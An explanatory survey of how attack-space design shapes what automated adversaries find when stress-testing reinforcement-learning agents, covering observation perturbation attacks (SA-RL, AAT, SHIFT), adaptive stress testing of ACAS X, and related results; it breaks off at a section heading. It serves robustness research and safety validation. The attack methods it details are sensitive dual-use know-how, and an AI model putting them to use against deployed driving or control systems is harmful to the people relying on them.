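# How the design of the attack space shapes what automated adversaries find in sequential decision-making agents

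## What does an automated adversary search through?

An automated adversary is a program that searches for ways to make another program fail. Engineers use adversaries to test agents that act over many steps, such as game players, simulated robots, self-driving cars and language models that operate software tools. Ordinary testing counts an agent's mistakes in typical conditions, whereas an adversary chooses the conditions, records what the agent does and uses the result to choose conditions more likely to make it fail. The adversary's designer decides beforehand what it may change, how much and when. These decisions determine its attack space, the set of attacks it can try. However long the search runs, it can't find failures that only attacks outside this space would cause.

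### The agent under test

Suppose a delivery robot carries a parcel across one floor of an office building. The floor is a grid of 100 cells, with the mail room in one corner, the recipient's desk in the opposite corner and an open stairwell somewhere between them. At each step the robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Its reward is +1 for reaching the desk and −1 for falling down the stairs.

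A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a task with five items: a set of states (here, the robot's position), a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The robot's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability that it takes action a when it observes state s. An episode is one run from the mail room to the end. The horizon is the number of steps the robot has, say 20, and the value of a policy is its average total discounted reward.

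The robot becomes a target agent, also called the victim or the system under test, when a tester freezes its policy and runs an adversary against it. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) points out that freezing is a realistic assumption because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop training it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

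Freezing the policy also separates test-time attacks, the subject here, from tampering with training. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" for attacks on the training stage, in which the attacker controls some of the training data, the labels, the model's parameters or the code. Evasion attacks leave the trained model unchanged and alter what it receives in use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also sort attacks by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies. Freezing removes policies and rewards from that list. Tampering with the policy would replace the thing being tested, and tampering with rewards does not change the behavior of a robot that no longer learns and does not read its rewards as input.

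### The adversary's own decision problem

The adversary can treat a robot with a frozen policy as part of its environment, because the robot responds to each situation with fixed probabilities, which the adversary can know or learn. The adversary therefore faces its own MDP, in which the actions are the changes it may make and the reward, in the simplest case, is the negative of the robot's. The form of this MDP depends on the attack surface, which is the part of the interaction the adversary can change.

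Suppose first that the adversary can falsify the robot's position reading. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, worked out this case. The robot stands at s, and the adversary reports a false position o from a permitted set B(s). The probability of the next state, as the adversary faces it, is

q(s′ | s, o) = Σₐ π(a | o) · p(s′ | s, a).

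The robot draws its action as if it were at o, but the action takes effect from s, its true position. A car that plans its route from a wrong GPS position and drives into a wall fails in the same way. The construction gives the adversary a large penalty for any report outside B(s), so an optimal adversary never sends one.

This kind of attack can also work on agents that don't use neural networks. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid with traps exactly, for an agent whose policy was a lookup table. The agent easily reached its goal without interference, but an adversary that could shift its reported position by one cell repeatedly led it into a trap. The weakness was in the policy itself, which was optimal only if the reported positions were accurate.

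On the environment surface the adversary leaves the readings alone and picks a disturbance x, such as a wet patch or a door that swings shut:

q(s′ | s, x) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a, x).

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used this form to test a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The adversary has its own reward function rather than the negative of the target's. It earns a bonus if the episode ends in a failure and otherwise receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the aircraft stayed from a near-collision. At every earlier step it receives the disturbance's log probability, which steers it towards plausible failures.

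The adversary may instead control another agent, say a second robot on the same floor, and choose its move b:

q(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a, b).

Gleave and colleagues observe that a two-player game between an adversary and a victim reduces to a single-player MDP when the victim's policy is fixed. The adversary can influence what the victim sees only by acting in their shared world. For example, a pedestrian can step in front of a car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

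The formulas differ in where the adversary's choice enters. A false observation enters π, so the robot decides wrongly in a world that behaves normally. A disturbance or a rival's move enters p, so the robot sees the true state but has to cope with a harder world. Disturbances and rival moves have the same mathematical form, and the distinction between them is partly a convention, since Lee and colleagues count pedestrians and other vehicles among possible disturbances. In their framework, though, each disturbance has a probability of occurring in normal operation, while a rival's move only has to be one the rival is physically able to make.

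### Optimal attacks

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the separate constructions into one, covering attacks on the true state, the observation, the action and the reward. Each step of the task splits into four moments. The environment enters a state, the target receives an observation, the environment receives the target's action, and the target receives a reward. At each moment, the attacker may replace that state, observation, action or reward with another from a feasible set. The attacker's state records what has happened so far within the step. The attacker's discount factor is γ^(1/4) because it moves four times for each step of the task. McMahan and colleagues call the result a meta-MDP. A designer who wants only one attack surface can restrict each of the other feasible sets to a single option that changes nothing.

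They proved that the best value any attack can achieve equals the optimal value of the meta-MDP, and that an optimal policy for the meta-MDP is an optimal attack. They also proved that the meta-MDP is only polynomially larger than the original task. An attacker who knows the environment and the target's policy can therefore compute an optimal attack in polynomial time, and one who knows neither can learn one from a polynomial number of interactions.

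If the delivery robot's adversary can report the true cell or any of its four neighbours at each step, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of reports over 20 steps. By planning backwards from the last step, the adversary has to evaluate only 10,000 combinations of cell, step and report.

The proofs assume that the target's policy is fixed and depends only on the current observation, that the attacker can observe the whole interaction, including the true state, and that the rewards either take finitely many values or are left alone by the attacker. McMahan and colleagues extend the construction to targets with a finite memory, but its size then depends on the policy written out as a table from histories to actions, which grows exponentially with the length of the memory. A bound that is polynomial in the number of possible observations is also of little use when the observations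 are camera images, because there are so many possible images. For large problems, the reduction gives ordinary reinforcement learning a well-posed objective but doesn't guarantee that the learner reaches the optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks in the 2021 paper when a neural network does the searching.

A small experiment by McMahan and colleagues compares attack surfaces on a 10-by-10 grid with lava cells and a horizon of 20. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava. Without an attack, its optimal policy has a value of 3. The attacker could act only in two corner regions, which the agent's best route crossed. An optimal attack on the agent's perceived position reduced the value to −100, and an optimal attack on its actions reduced it to −160. An attack on the true state reduced the value only to 0, even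 though it can move the agent itself, because an agent that observes it is in lava walks out. One grid can't establish which surface is worst in general, but this result shows that the attack that seems most powerful can do the least damage.

Computing a defence is harder than computing an attack. McMahan and colleagues show that finding even a near-optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can alter observations, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. This is because an agent that cannot trust its observations has to infer its state from its history. The same paper gives polynomial-time defences for cases where the attacker cannot alter observations and the agent sees the full state.

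### The choices that define an attack space

Seven choices settle what an adversary can find.

| Choice | What the designer decides | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Which part of the interaction the adversary may change | The position reading, the floor, or a second robot |
| Budget | How large or how frequent the changes may be | Readings wrong by at most one cell |
| Timing | At which moments the adversary may act | Only near the stairwell |
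| Levels of decision | Whether one policy picks every change or an upper level sets aims for a lower one | "Steer it towards the stairs", then the readings that do so |
| Reward | Which outcomes count as success | Any late parcel, or only a fall |
| Access | Whether the adversary can read the target's internals | The policy's weights, or only the robot's movements |
| Starting point | Where episodes begin, and whether the adversary chooses | The mail room, or any cell |

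The adversary needs a budget because the problem is trivial without one, as Zhang and colleagues note in the 2020 paper; a robot that receives arbitrary readings is in effect blind. They suggest limiting B(s) to neighbouring states, such as those within a sensor's normal error. Some budgets also change the adversary's MDP. If the designer allows three false readings per episode, the adversary's state has to include how many it has already used, so that it can weigh using one now against keeping it for the stairwell.

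The adversary's reward determines which failures it searches for. For example, an adversary rewarded for late parcels may never learn to cause a fall. McMahan and colleagues allow this reward to be any function of the state, the action and the reward the target receives. Using the negative of the target's reward produces the most damaging attack, while a reward of 1 whenever the target's action matches a chosen policy produces an attacker that takes over the target's behaviour, whether or not harm results.

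With white-box access, the adversary can use the target's internals, such as the gradients that show how a small change in input would shift its action. With black-box access, it can use only the target's behaviour. This limits the adversary less than it might seem to, because the reduction already treats the target as part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained adversaries just by running the target many times.

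Some adversaries act only once. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) let the adversary choose the initial conditions, such as the shape of a race track or a humanoid's standing pose, but not intervene afterwards. Splitting the adversary's decision into two levels, by contrast, may leave the permitted changes the same and alter only how many options the search must compare at a time.

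### What a search can establish

A requirement such as "the robot never falls down the stairs" covers every episode, so a single fall refutes it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this a safety property, meaning that some bad event will not occur, and distinguishes it from a liveness property, meaning that some good event eventually occurs. No finite run can refute "the robot eventually delivers the parcel", but if the requirement sets a deadline of 20 steps, a single late run refutes it. Lee and colleagues had their adversary choose the simulator's random seeds, so that replaying the seeds reproduces the failure exactly.

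The discovery proves that a failure exists in that simulator under those permitted changes, but the failure may be of little interest. Lee and colleagues remark that an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and that no driver could avoid the crash.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence than one that finds some, because the target may be robust or the adversary may be poor. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, calls a model obscure to an adversary if it has many failures that the adversary does not find. Sequential agents show the same effect. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues compared their learned adversary with an earlier attack, then considered strong, on two simulated walking robots. Both attacks altered the robots' observations. The earlier attack brought the robots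 to a halt, with a positive reward less than a tenth of the normal one, while the learned adversary made them run backwards and collect large negative rewards. A tester who had only the earlier attack would have concluded that halting was the worst case.

Rare failures are harder to find, and the simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes. According to Corso and colleagues, sampling more without finding a failure raises confidence in the agent, and testers can measure how densely their trials fill the space of disturbances. But that space grows exponentially with the horizon, and estimating a failure probability from a test with no failures requires further assumptions about how the tester drew the trials.

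When a problem is small enough, a planner can solve the adversary's MDP exactly and find the true worst case. If it finds no failure, none exists within that attack space. McMahan and colleagues obtained such a guarantee on a grid where they knew which two regions the attacker could reach. They computed a route between those regions that keeps its full value of 3 under every permitted attack. The guarantee would no longer hold if the attacker could also reach the cells between them.

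## What does altering the agent's observations reveal?

An observation adversary changes only the agent's readings, and only within the permitted set B(s). That set is usually a ball of radius ε around the true state, so each number in the reading can differ from its true value by at most ε. On the office floor, ε could be one cell. In a camera image, an ε of 15/255 lets the adversary shift each pixel by up to 15 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

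Zhang and colleagues named this model the state-adversarial MDP in 2020. For a fixed policy π, the value of state s under the worst attack satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The adversary picks the reading that minimises the next reward plus the discounted value of the state the robot reaches. An attack that ignores the last term, γV(s′), minimises only the immediate reward. Much of the work on observation attacks amounts to finding better ways to estimate that term.

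The adversary's power also depends on the policy. At s it can induce only the action probabilities that π gives for some reading inside the ball, so if the robot acts identically on all of those readings, the attack does nothing. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in value is at most

2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R| · D.

Here max|R| is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest total variation distance (the biggest gap in the probability of any set of actions) between the policy's behaviour at a true state and at a permitted false one. The guarantee is weak for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 19,800 · max|R| · D, but no two policies can differ in value by more than 200 · max|R|. The bound is therefore informative only when D is below about 0.01.

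### Attacking every step, or the right one

The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents used methods from image classification. In 2017 Sandy Huang and colleagues attacked every frame of Atari games with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to make the network's preferred action less likely, then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the chosen direction. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called attacking every frame the "uniform attack" and objected that it treats the frames of a game as unrelated images.

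In Pong, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, a wrong move is costly when the ball is about to arrive and harmless when it is far away. Lin and colleagues timed their attack by the agent's own preferences. At each step they computed

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

and attacked only if c(s) reached a threshold. The perturbation then pushed the agent towards its lowest-rated action. In one game of Pong, a perturbation at step 84, with the ball close, switched the paddle from up to down and the agent missed. A perturbation at step 25 had no effect on the score. Across five Atari games and two kinds of agent, the strategically-timed attack removed as much reward on average as the uniform attack while altering only 25% of the frames.

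That amount of reward depends on the agent and on the attacker's access. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, ran both kinds of attack on the game Breakout. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, averaged 356 points without interference. Its score fell to 34 under the gradient attack at every step and to 58 under the timed attack. When the attacker could not read the agent's network and had to compute perturbations on a substitute agent, the DQN agent scored 118 under the gradient attack and 68 under the timed one, so altering more frames does not reliably do more damage.

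The timing rule works only if the agent's preferences reflect how much its choice of action matters. A robot in a wide corridor may rate two turnings equally, so c is close to zero, even though one leads towards the stairwell and would make a later attack much easier.

### How a local attack misses the worst trap

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) used two small grids to prove that per-step attacks can exclude the worst outcome. In the first grid, the agent's best and worst routes share a cell, and both require it to move right from there. In the office, this cell could be the only door out of the mail room, if the corridor behind it leads to both the desk and the stairwell. An attack that pushes the robot off its preferred action at every step also pushes it away from the door, which makes a fall less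 likely. The worst adversary would wait until the robot was through the door before interfering.

Choosing when to attack solves this problem, but the attack still has a limited choice of actions. At each cell, it can either let the robot take its own action or substitute the one that the attack algorithm produces. If reaching the stairs requires a third action, the robot never gets there. Qiaoben and colleagues stated their proofs for untargeted attacks, which only try to move the agent off its preferred action. Lin and colleagues' timed attack does target a particular action, but it picks the one the agent currently rates lowest, so it still fails whenever that action doesn't lead to the stairs.

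Both proofs show only that such environments exist. Testing whether the difference matters in practice requires building attacks that look ahead and comparing the damage they do with that of attacks that don't.

### Attacks that plan

Lin and colleagues' second attack, the enchanting attack, tries to bring the agent to a chosen state after a given number of steps. A video-prediction network forecasts the screen that a sequence of actions would produce. The adversary samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, and uses those to generate better candidates. It then perturbs the current frame to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence. After each step it plans again from the new state, in case the agent took a different action.

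Lin and colleagues used target states that random action sequences had reached from ten different points in each game. In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent to the target within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the video predictions were less accurate. The target states were not necessarily bad for the agent, so the success rate doesn't measure harm. But an adversary that knows which states are dangerous can steer the agent towards them in the same way.

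Qiaoben and colleagues first train a separate "deceptive" policy to collect as little reward as possible in the unaltered game. They then perturb the target's observations so that its action probabilities come close to those of the deceptive policy. In several Atari games, this attack drove the score almost to the minimum. It depends on the perturbation bound ε being large enough to make the target imitate the deceptive policy. When ε is too small, steering the target toward a less harmful policy that it can be made to imitate may do more damage.

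### An adversary trained on whole episodes

The learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, usually called SA-RL, is a flat adversary that plans and perturbs with a single network. At each step the network takes the true state and outputs a perturbation. The program clips this to the ball, passes the altered reading to the frozen agent, and records the negative of the agent's reward as the adversary's reward. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the network to increase the adversary's total reward over the episode. Because later rewards count towards that total, the adversary can learn to do less damage now in order to do more later.

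Zhang and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on four simulated robots whose reward depends mostly on moving forwards. The table gives the average reward per episode, and all attacks in a row have the same ε. At each step, the maximal action difference attack chooses the reading that changes the agent's action most. Robust Sarsa uses a learned estimate of each action's long-run value.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
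|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

All the attacks in a row have the same attack space, so the differences within a row come from how each adversary uses it. Changing the action as much as possible at every step does less harm on all four robots than either attack that estimates long-run consequences. The evidence that SA-RL does more harm than Robust Sarsa is strong for Ant and HalfCheetah, but for Hopper and Walker2d the gap is smaller than the spread between episodes.

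Hardened agents show more clearly how misleading a weak attack can be. Zhang and colleagues also tested robots trained to act similarly when their readings differ only slightly. For the hardened Walker2d, an older attack that follows the gradient of a value estimate raised the average reward from 4,487 to 4,875, while SA-RL reduced it to 2,908.

Zhang and colleagues separate two sources of these failures. The neural network may respond erratically to tiny changes in its input, or the policy may work well only when the readings are right. Training the agent to act similarly on similar readings addresses the first problem, and training it alongside a learned adversary is meant to address the second. Under the strongest of their attacks on Ant, the agent's reward was 2,511 with the first method alone, 716 with the second alone, and 3,765 with the two combined, so both weaknesses seem to be present.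 Memory also helped in the same paper's grid with traps, where a controller that used past readings almost eliminated the adversary's effect.

SA-RL struggles when the agent observes images. Qiaoben and colleagues point out that an Atari observation has more than 6,000 dimensions, and a learned adversary has to search all of them for a useful perturbation. One response is PA-AD, a two-level attack that learns only the direction in which to push the agent's policy and uses an optimiser to find the pixel changes that push it that way.

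### Perturbations that change slowly

All the attacks so far may push a reading as far as possible one way at one step and as far as possible the other way at the next. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, compare this to a wind that blows hard from the southeast and a moment later from the northwest. They add a second limit. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, the adversary must satisfy both

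‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so swinging from one extreme to the other takes ten steps. They expected a walking robot to have more trouble balancing against steady pressure than against pushes that alternate between left and right.

They also argue that the smaller space can make the adversary stronger if the strongest attack lies inside it. This can only be true of what a search finds with limited training, where it makes good sense because less of the training is wasted on erratic perturbations. The smaller space cannot contain a stronger attack than the larger one, since the looser rules permit every attack that the tighter rules permit. (Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect.)

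Liang and colleagues tested this on WocaR-PPO, an agent hardened against worst-case perturbations, by training adversaries with different values of ε̄. The attack worked well at 0.02, while values near zero restricted the adversary too much. As ε̄ rose above 0.02, the agent's reward went back up, because the adversaries failed to find the attack that had succeeded at 0.02, or one as good, even though they were still free to use it. This supports the argument and also shows that WocaR-PPO was less robust than the standard test had indicated.

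The benefit depends on the target. Liang and colleagues trained their own agents, called GRAD, against a growing collection of adversaries, and these agents' reward held steady as ε̄ increased. Under slowly changing attacks on observations, GRAD earned on average 45% more reward than the strongest alternative. The limit also seems to have little effect in at least one game with image input. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested PA-AD on Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, with and without the limit. The target, an agent with a strong defence, scored 28.5 with the limit and 29.0 without it, a difference well within the noise.

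A more recent attack, the Advantage-based Adversarial Transformer (AAT) by He and colleagues, encourages continuity but does not require it. AAT generates each perturbation from the recent history of states, actions and its own earlier perturbations, over short, medium and long windows. It learns from recorded attacks and favours perturbations that it estimates will harm the target more than the usual one in that situation.

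On Breakout, AAT cut the score of an agent trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, from 427 to 7, while the best of the other attacks cut it to 34. When the attackers had to work through a substitute agent, the scores were 20 with AAT and 48 with the best other attack. Breakout with a PPO agent is a favourable case for AAT, though. TSGE, another attack that uses a deceptive policy, did as well as AAT against DQN (6.4 points against 6.6). He and colleagues put AAT's overall advantage over earlier attacks that learn from future rewards at about 3%.

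The contrast with per-step attacks is much larger. He and colleagues defended twelve Pong agents in three ways. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. Under the gradient attack at every step, the agents still scored between 16 and 20, about as well as without any attack, but under AAT they scored between −1 and −12. AAT was the strongest attack on eight of the twelve agents. On the other four, either PA-AD or another learned attack did more damage.

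The kind of failure changed too. In a simulated football game, gradient attacks often made the player with the ball lose control of it, which reduced the immediate reward to zero. AAT tended to make the player pass to opponents, which led to goals against the team. A tester who used only the gradient attacks would have missed this more damaging mistake.

It is less certain that the continuity itself causes the improvement. If the target acts only on its current input, the best adversary also needs only the current state, as the equation for V(s) shows. Against such a target, AAT's memory does not make a more damaging attack possible, so any gain must come from a more effective search.

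### Changing what the picture means

A small ε keeps a false image close to the true one, but it also limits how much an attack can change the image's content. In a driving simulator, Sun and colleagues ran a standard gradient attack with a budget of 15/255. The noise was plainly visible, but the pedestrians at the crossing still appeared in the image. They attribute the success of recent defences largely to this limitation of the attacks. Some of these defences clean the observation before the agent acts on it. They use a diffusion model, a generative network that builds images by removing noise step by step, and this works well when the attack consists of noise.

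The SHIFT attack requires the altered frame to look realistic, rather than to stay within a fixed distance of the true frame. A diffusion model trained on normal play learns to generate the next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, the adversary uses the target's estimates of how good each action is to steer the generated frame towards one that prompts a bad action. A second network penalises frames that look unlike normal play.

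SHIFT comes in two versions. SHIFT-O continues from the true history and can, for instance, remove the pedestrians from an otherwise accurate view of the crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames the agent has already received, so it builds an imaginary drive in which the car has passed the crossing while the real car is still approaching it.

On Freeway, Sun and colleagues compared attacks on an agent protected by a diffusion-based defence. An undefended agent scores 34.1 there when nobody interferes.

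| Attack | Score | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10% |
| Rotating the image by one degree | 27.2 | 27% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 23% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51% |

Rotating the image changes more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O does but lowers its score far less. As with the walking robots, a larger change in action does not necessarily lead to a larger loss.

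Sun and colleagues also tested SHIFT at a quarter of the steps, where SHIFT-I reduced the score further, to 7.4. Between attacked steps, SHIFT-I keeps showing the agent the imaginary game without steering it. The agent therefore never sees a true frame, so this result is not comparable with Lin and colleagues' 25%. SHIFT-O shows the true frames between attacked steps, and it left the agent with 28.0 points when it attacked a quarter of the steps.

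An agent shown a convincing film of some other drive will crash, as would a human driver, so SHIFT-I mainly tests whether the agent can detect the deception. A single true frame would be enough to reveal it. SHIFT-O is more informative about the policy because most of what the agent sees is correct, but objects vanish abruptly, which an agent with a good memory might notice. Sun and colleagues describe this as a trilemma, in which current attacks achieve only two of three goals at once: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting what the agent has already seen, and staying close to the truth.

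### Searching over the attacks themselves

Every result above depends on settings that people chose, such as the budget, the number of optimisation steps and the type of attack. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates that choice. Its main target is DreamerV3, an agent that makes decisions using a learned predictive model of its environment, so a false frame can distort the agent's predictions as well as its next action.

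WMAttack searches over five families of attack and their settings. Four of the families come from image classification. The search starts with settings that worked on tasks where the agent's internal states behaved similarly. A small language model then proposes new candidates based on the results, and WMAttack retests the promising ones with more episodes.

On 26 Atari games, WMAttack reduced normalised reward by an average of 1.03, compared with 0.45 for random search and 0.50 for another search guided by feedback. On 20 simulated control tasks, the corresponding drops were 0.68, 0.35 and 0.32. WMAttack found the strongest attack on 24 of the 26 games and 18 of the 20 control tasks. All three methods searched the same space with the same evaluation budget, but WMAttack took more time, about twice as much on the control tasks. The most successful attack family differed between Atari and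 the control tasks, so a tester who used only the best family from one set would have overestimated the agent's robustness on the other.

It is less clear which part of WMAttack produces the gain. In an additional Atari comparison by Guo and colleagues, the full method reached a drop of 0.67, and a version with neither the retrieval of earlier settings nor the refinement reached 0.62. With different language models, the main Atari result ranged from 0.72 to 1.03. The safest conclusion is that hand-picked settings, and even random search, can miss much stronger attacks in the same space.

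### Failures that false observations cannot produce

The adversary changes only the agent's readings, so the agent could have produced any resulting episode by taking the same actions with accurate readings. This attack space does not include cases where the agent sees the situation correctly and still cannot cope with it. Zhang and colleagues recommend a different model, the robust MDP, for changes in physical properties such as mass or length.

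The policy also limits which failures an attack can cause. If no reading within the ball would make the robot turn left at a certain cell, no attack can make it turn left there. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the normally optimal policy gets no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random loses none of its usual reward. An agent that ignored its sensors would pass every test that alters observations, so robustness scores mean little without the agent's ordinary performance for comparison.

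Some of the false observations an attacker is allowed to create resemble real faults, such as an ordinary GPS error. The match is closest when the observation is a short list of measurements and ε comes from the known error of the sensors. Even then, real errors are not chosen to make the agent fail. In the experiments on walking robots, random noise with the same ε reduced the agents' reward by 7% to 34%, while SA-RL reduced it by at least three-quarters. The learned attack shows that a disastrous pattern of errors exists within the sensors' tolerance, but not that this pattern is likely.

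A sensor that has drifted out of calibration tends to err in the same direction from one step to the next, so the slowly changing attacks model it better than attacks that may reverse at every step. Pixel noise computed from the agent's gradients has no natural counterpart. Adding it would take an intruder somewhere between the camera and the network, although Lin and colleagues mention that paint on a traffic sign could fool a car from outside. SHIFT also needs an intruder, who must know the true state at every moment, the agent's policy and its defences. But the error in the frame without pedestrians can occur without an adversary, because a perception system that fails to detect a pedestrian gives the rest of the car the same false picture.

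## What does altering the environment reveal?

Altering the environment can expose failures that false readings cannot, as when a delivery robot sees a door swinging shut and brakes too late.

Testers change the environment in three ways. They can alter the starting conditions, for example by leaving a trolley in the office corridor before the robot sets off. They can introduce a disturbance during the episode, such as somebody opening a door at step 7. They can also change the layout or physics for the whole run, for example by moving the walls or making the floor slippery.

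The adversary chooses starting conditions and layouts once, before it has seen the robot do anything, but it applies disturbances in sequence and can choose each one in response to what the robot has just done.

Adversaries that design layouts often have a lot of freedom. In *Learning to Design Games* (2017), the environment arranges the walls of a maze to maximise the number of steps an agent needs to cross it. The adversary in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) builds mazes for training agents by placing up to 60 walls on a 13-by-13 grid, then choosing the goal and the agent's starting position. An adversary with that much freedom could wall off the goal, but a maze that no agent can solve reveals nothing about a particular agent. It is more useful to know whether an agent that does well on average fails in some settings it should manage. Ruderman,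 Everett and colleagues investigate this in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST), the method that Lee and colleagues applied to aircraft, deals with unavoidable failures by looking for the most likely failure instead of just any failure. It needs a simulator in which the target agent and its surroundings interact step by step, a set E of failure states, and a disturbance model p(x | s), which gives the probability of disturbance x in state s. Engineers can fit this model to data or base it on expert judgement. The adversary then tries to solve

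maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T being in E.

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so adaptive stress testing (AST) replaces the product of the step probabilities with a sum of their logarithms. The adversary therefore receives a log probability at each step. A final bonus for a failure, or a penalty for ending without one, makes it prioritise finding a failure over keeping the sequence of events likely.

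*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines the penalty as −α − β · f(s). The constant α is large enough that even a very unlikely failure scores better than a harmless episode. The term f(s) is an optional heuristic, such as the final distance between a car and a pedestrian, that reduces the adversary's penalty for a near miss.

As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a car approaches a pedestrian crossing in a simulation that lasts four steps. At each step the pedestrian keeps walking with probability 0.90, stops with probability 0.09 or starts running with probability 0.01. Independently, the car's sensor detects the pedestrian with probability 0.95 and misses them with probability 0.05. Suppose also that two paths end in a collision.

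| Path | Disturbances | Probability | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pedestrian runs at step 3; the sensor always works | 0.9³ × 0.01 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0059 | −5.13 |
| B | The pedestrian walks throughout; the sensor misses them at steps 2 and 3 | 0.9⁴ × 0.95² × 0.05² ≈ 0.0015 | −6.52 |

Path A is about four times as likely, so AST should return it. An uneventful crossing is far more likely than either path, with a probability of 0.53 and a sum of −0.63, so the adversary would choose it if there were no penalty for ending without a failure. A penalty of 100 lowers the crossing's total to −100.63.

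The ranking depends on the disturbance model. If the sensor missed the pedestrian 15% of the time, path B would be 2.8 times as likely as path A, and the engineers would shift their attention from running pedestrians to a faulty detector.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer point out that the most likely failure sets an upper limit on the likelihood of every other failure. The limit applies to each path separately, so many unlikely paths can still add up to a considerable risk. The limit also holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that AST can settle on a local maximum.

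### Near-collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes as compiled programs that hid their internal state. The adversary could change how pilots flew when they had no instruction, but only their speed and turning when they had one. Everything else was deterministic. The sensors had no noise, and pilots waited five seconds before following the first instruction exactly.

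The adversary chose only the random seeds that the simulator used to generate disturbances. Lee and colleagues searched over these seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial seed sequences and plays each one out to the end with randomly chosen seeds. The search returns most often to branches that have scored well, with a bonus for branches it has rarely tried.

The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft passed within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is the search's success rate, not an estimate of how often aircraft nearly collide. For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

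Several of the failures involved timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after ACAS X issued its instruction but before the pilots responded, so the aircraft told to climb did so from below the other. Other failures needed unusually sharp turns, or a pilot who did the opposite of the instruction during the five-second delay.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. The most useful of these came from a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair exchanges messages to set which aircraft will climb and which will descend, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

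Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They rewarded the adversary when only one system failed. This helps to exclude hopeless situations, since the other system's success shows that a similar encounter was survivable. Searching from 2,700 starting encounters for each type of failure, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed.

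### A car at a crossing

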